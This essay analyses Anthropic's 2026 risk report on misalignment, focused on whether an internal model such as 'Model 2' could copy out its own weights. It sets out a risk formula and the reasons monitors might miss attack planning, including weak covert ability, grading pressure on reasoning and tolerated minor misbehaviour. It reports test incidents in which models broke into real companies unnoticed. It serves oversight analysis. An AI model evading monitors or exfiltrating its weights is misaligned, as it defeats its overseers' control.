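In June, Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its summary at first described the alignment risk as "low", but on 25 June the company corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's risk report of 14 August raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February.

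According to the security writer at ai.rud.is (2026), models' growing ability to hack is the largest single cause of changes in the report, affecting the misalignment rating, the monitoring and the appendix on weight security. Yet hacking has no chapter or formal rating of its own, and no threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. Hacking skill helps with nearly every step of weight theft, so a model could become much better at stealing weights without crossing any of the policy's thresholds.

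The report covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July and described its tightened controls at the end of August, so the assessment may not fully reflect either.

It does cover an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2, which the company plans to keep for internal use. Zvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse, but it does not reduce the risk of self-exfiltration and may increase it, because a model that does researchers' work is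 likely to have more of the access it would need to escape than one that answers customers.

The argument for a low rating has a formal structure, which Zvi sets out claim by claim. It divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in a few. The risk is then the sum, over these three kinds, of

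*p* × *h* × *u*,

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* the harm to expect from it and *u* the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For an escape in a single session, the unknown kind that appears in few situations matters most, and Anthropic is less confident about it than about the kind that would appear everywhere.

Anthropic argues that *u* is small because a model would have to think a good deal about any serious attack before it could succeed even once, so monitors would catch the model at least once. For self-exfiltration, Anthropic argues that it would catch the attempt and then limit the damage. The whole argument depends on the claim that its models are bad at acting covertly. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and it is concerned that it might be.

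Zvi accepts that the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now and agrees with the overall rating of "low", but is "unconvinced that they can reliably stop future self-exfiltration". One objection is that Anthropic already finds and tolerates some minor misbehaviour, and the reasoning before a serious attempt might not look very different. Monitors could then record the warning without anyone acting on it, much as OpenAI staff noticed parts of their agents' activity in May, June and July and did not stop it.

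Training may also have made the reasoning less informative. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that some of Opus 4's training had probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and said it had moved away from this with newer models. Zvi lists among the August report's disclosures that models' reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". A clean record of reasoning is weaker evidence the more a model has learned that its reasoning affects its grades.

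Zvi's strongest objection is that Anthropic didn't notice when its models broke into real companies during tests, and found out only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Zvi exaggerates the scale by treating all 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed as having had unintended internet access, and a partner's test environment is a poor guide to how closely Anthropic watches its weights. Even so, the episode is evidence against Anthropic's expectation that it would notice an attempt to copy them.

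Zvi is least sympathetic to the claim that Anthropic could limit the harm after an escape, and sees no reason to presume that an escaped Model 2 would be anything other than "quite bad". Zvi also suspects that the argument depends on a high bar for what counts as harm, and thinks it fails even with that bar. This objection seems right. If Anthropic responded quickly, it might find the computer running a copy and get it shut down. That would help a lot, but Anthropic couldn't establish that no other copy exists.

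A more general complaint is that Anthropic treats its list of eight dangers as representative of everything that could go wrong. Zvi points out that a developer's prepared answers to the dangers on a list don't show how well it would handle one it didn't foresee. The complaint has less force here because self-exfiltration is on the list, but it still applies to unforeseen methods of self-exfiltration, and the summer's incidents included several things that their developers had not foreseen.

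According to Axios, OpenAI was also slowing the release of its model Astra in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Astra has since been released. Such an assessment is relevant to whether a model could break through a barrier, but it doesn't establish whether there is a path from the environment where the model works to its weights. That depends on how the developer has arranged its systems.

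### Who can check these assessments

Outsiders can read Anthropic's reasoning but can't verify much of it, because the company removes details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Assessing the risk of weight theft often depends on those details.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for future obligations, although Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for Opus 4. The report received an unusual amount of checking, and was released with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Anthropic gave METR the passages removed from the published report and asked it to comment on whether removing them was appropriate. It also gave METR more details about the training that might have affected Opus 4's reasoning.

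For the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview assessments, Anthropic promised to show the removed text to some external reviewers. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. Zvi notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report, and thinks it should at least request one for the next.

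In September, Anthropic announced that it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour between system cards, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Outsiders should hear about incidents sooner as a result, but they won't learn from this process how fast data can leave Anthropic's network or which agents can read the weights. They would need to know both to judge whether a model could copy out its weights within one session.
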